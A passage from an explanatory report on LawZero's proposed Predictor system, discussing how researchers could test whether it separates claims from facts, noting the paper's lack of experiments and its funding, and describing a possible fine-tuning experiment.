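A variable that merely copies expert opinion fails the last test, but one that follows expert opinion with a little added uncertainty passes. To detect the second kind, researchers would need measurements that contradict the experts and that the Predictor hasn't seen. The test on unfamiliar kinds of statements could provide them. Researchers could remove all the measurements for one class of compounds from the training data, leave in what people said about those compounds, and then check the Predictor's answers against the removed measurements.

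LawZero's July 2026 announcement says that the distinction between "someone claimed X is true" and "X is true" lets the system learn from human text without absorbing human biases as if they were established facts, but in the paper this is still an assumption to be tested.

The paper reports no experiments. LawZero's *Research* page includes an experimental study, but it tests whether existing language models can detect artificial disturbances in their own activations, not whether contextualized training works. On July 27, 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA. LawZero said these resources would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. BetaKit reports that the money from Canada and Germany will also pay for computing and more researchers. *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article from Be Giant, still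 describes the system as something researchers are building.

An experiment requiring less computation would fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data. Bengio and colleagues say that this could provide evidence about the advantages of their approach, although they don't want to build the final Predictor this way. The results would be hard to interpret, because such a model has already learned from ordinary text how facts and opinions relate. That earlier training might explain why the model succeeded or failed at separating them after fine-tuning.
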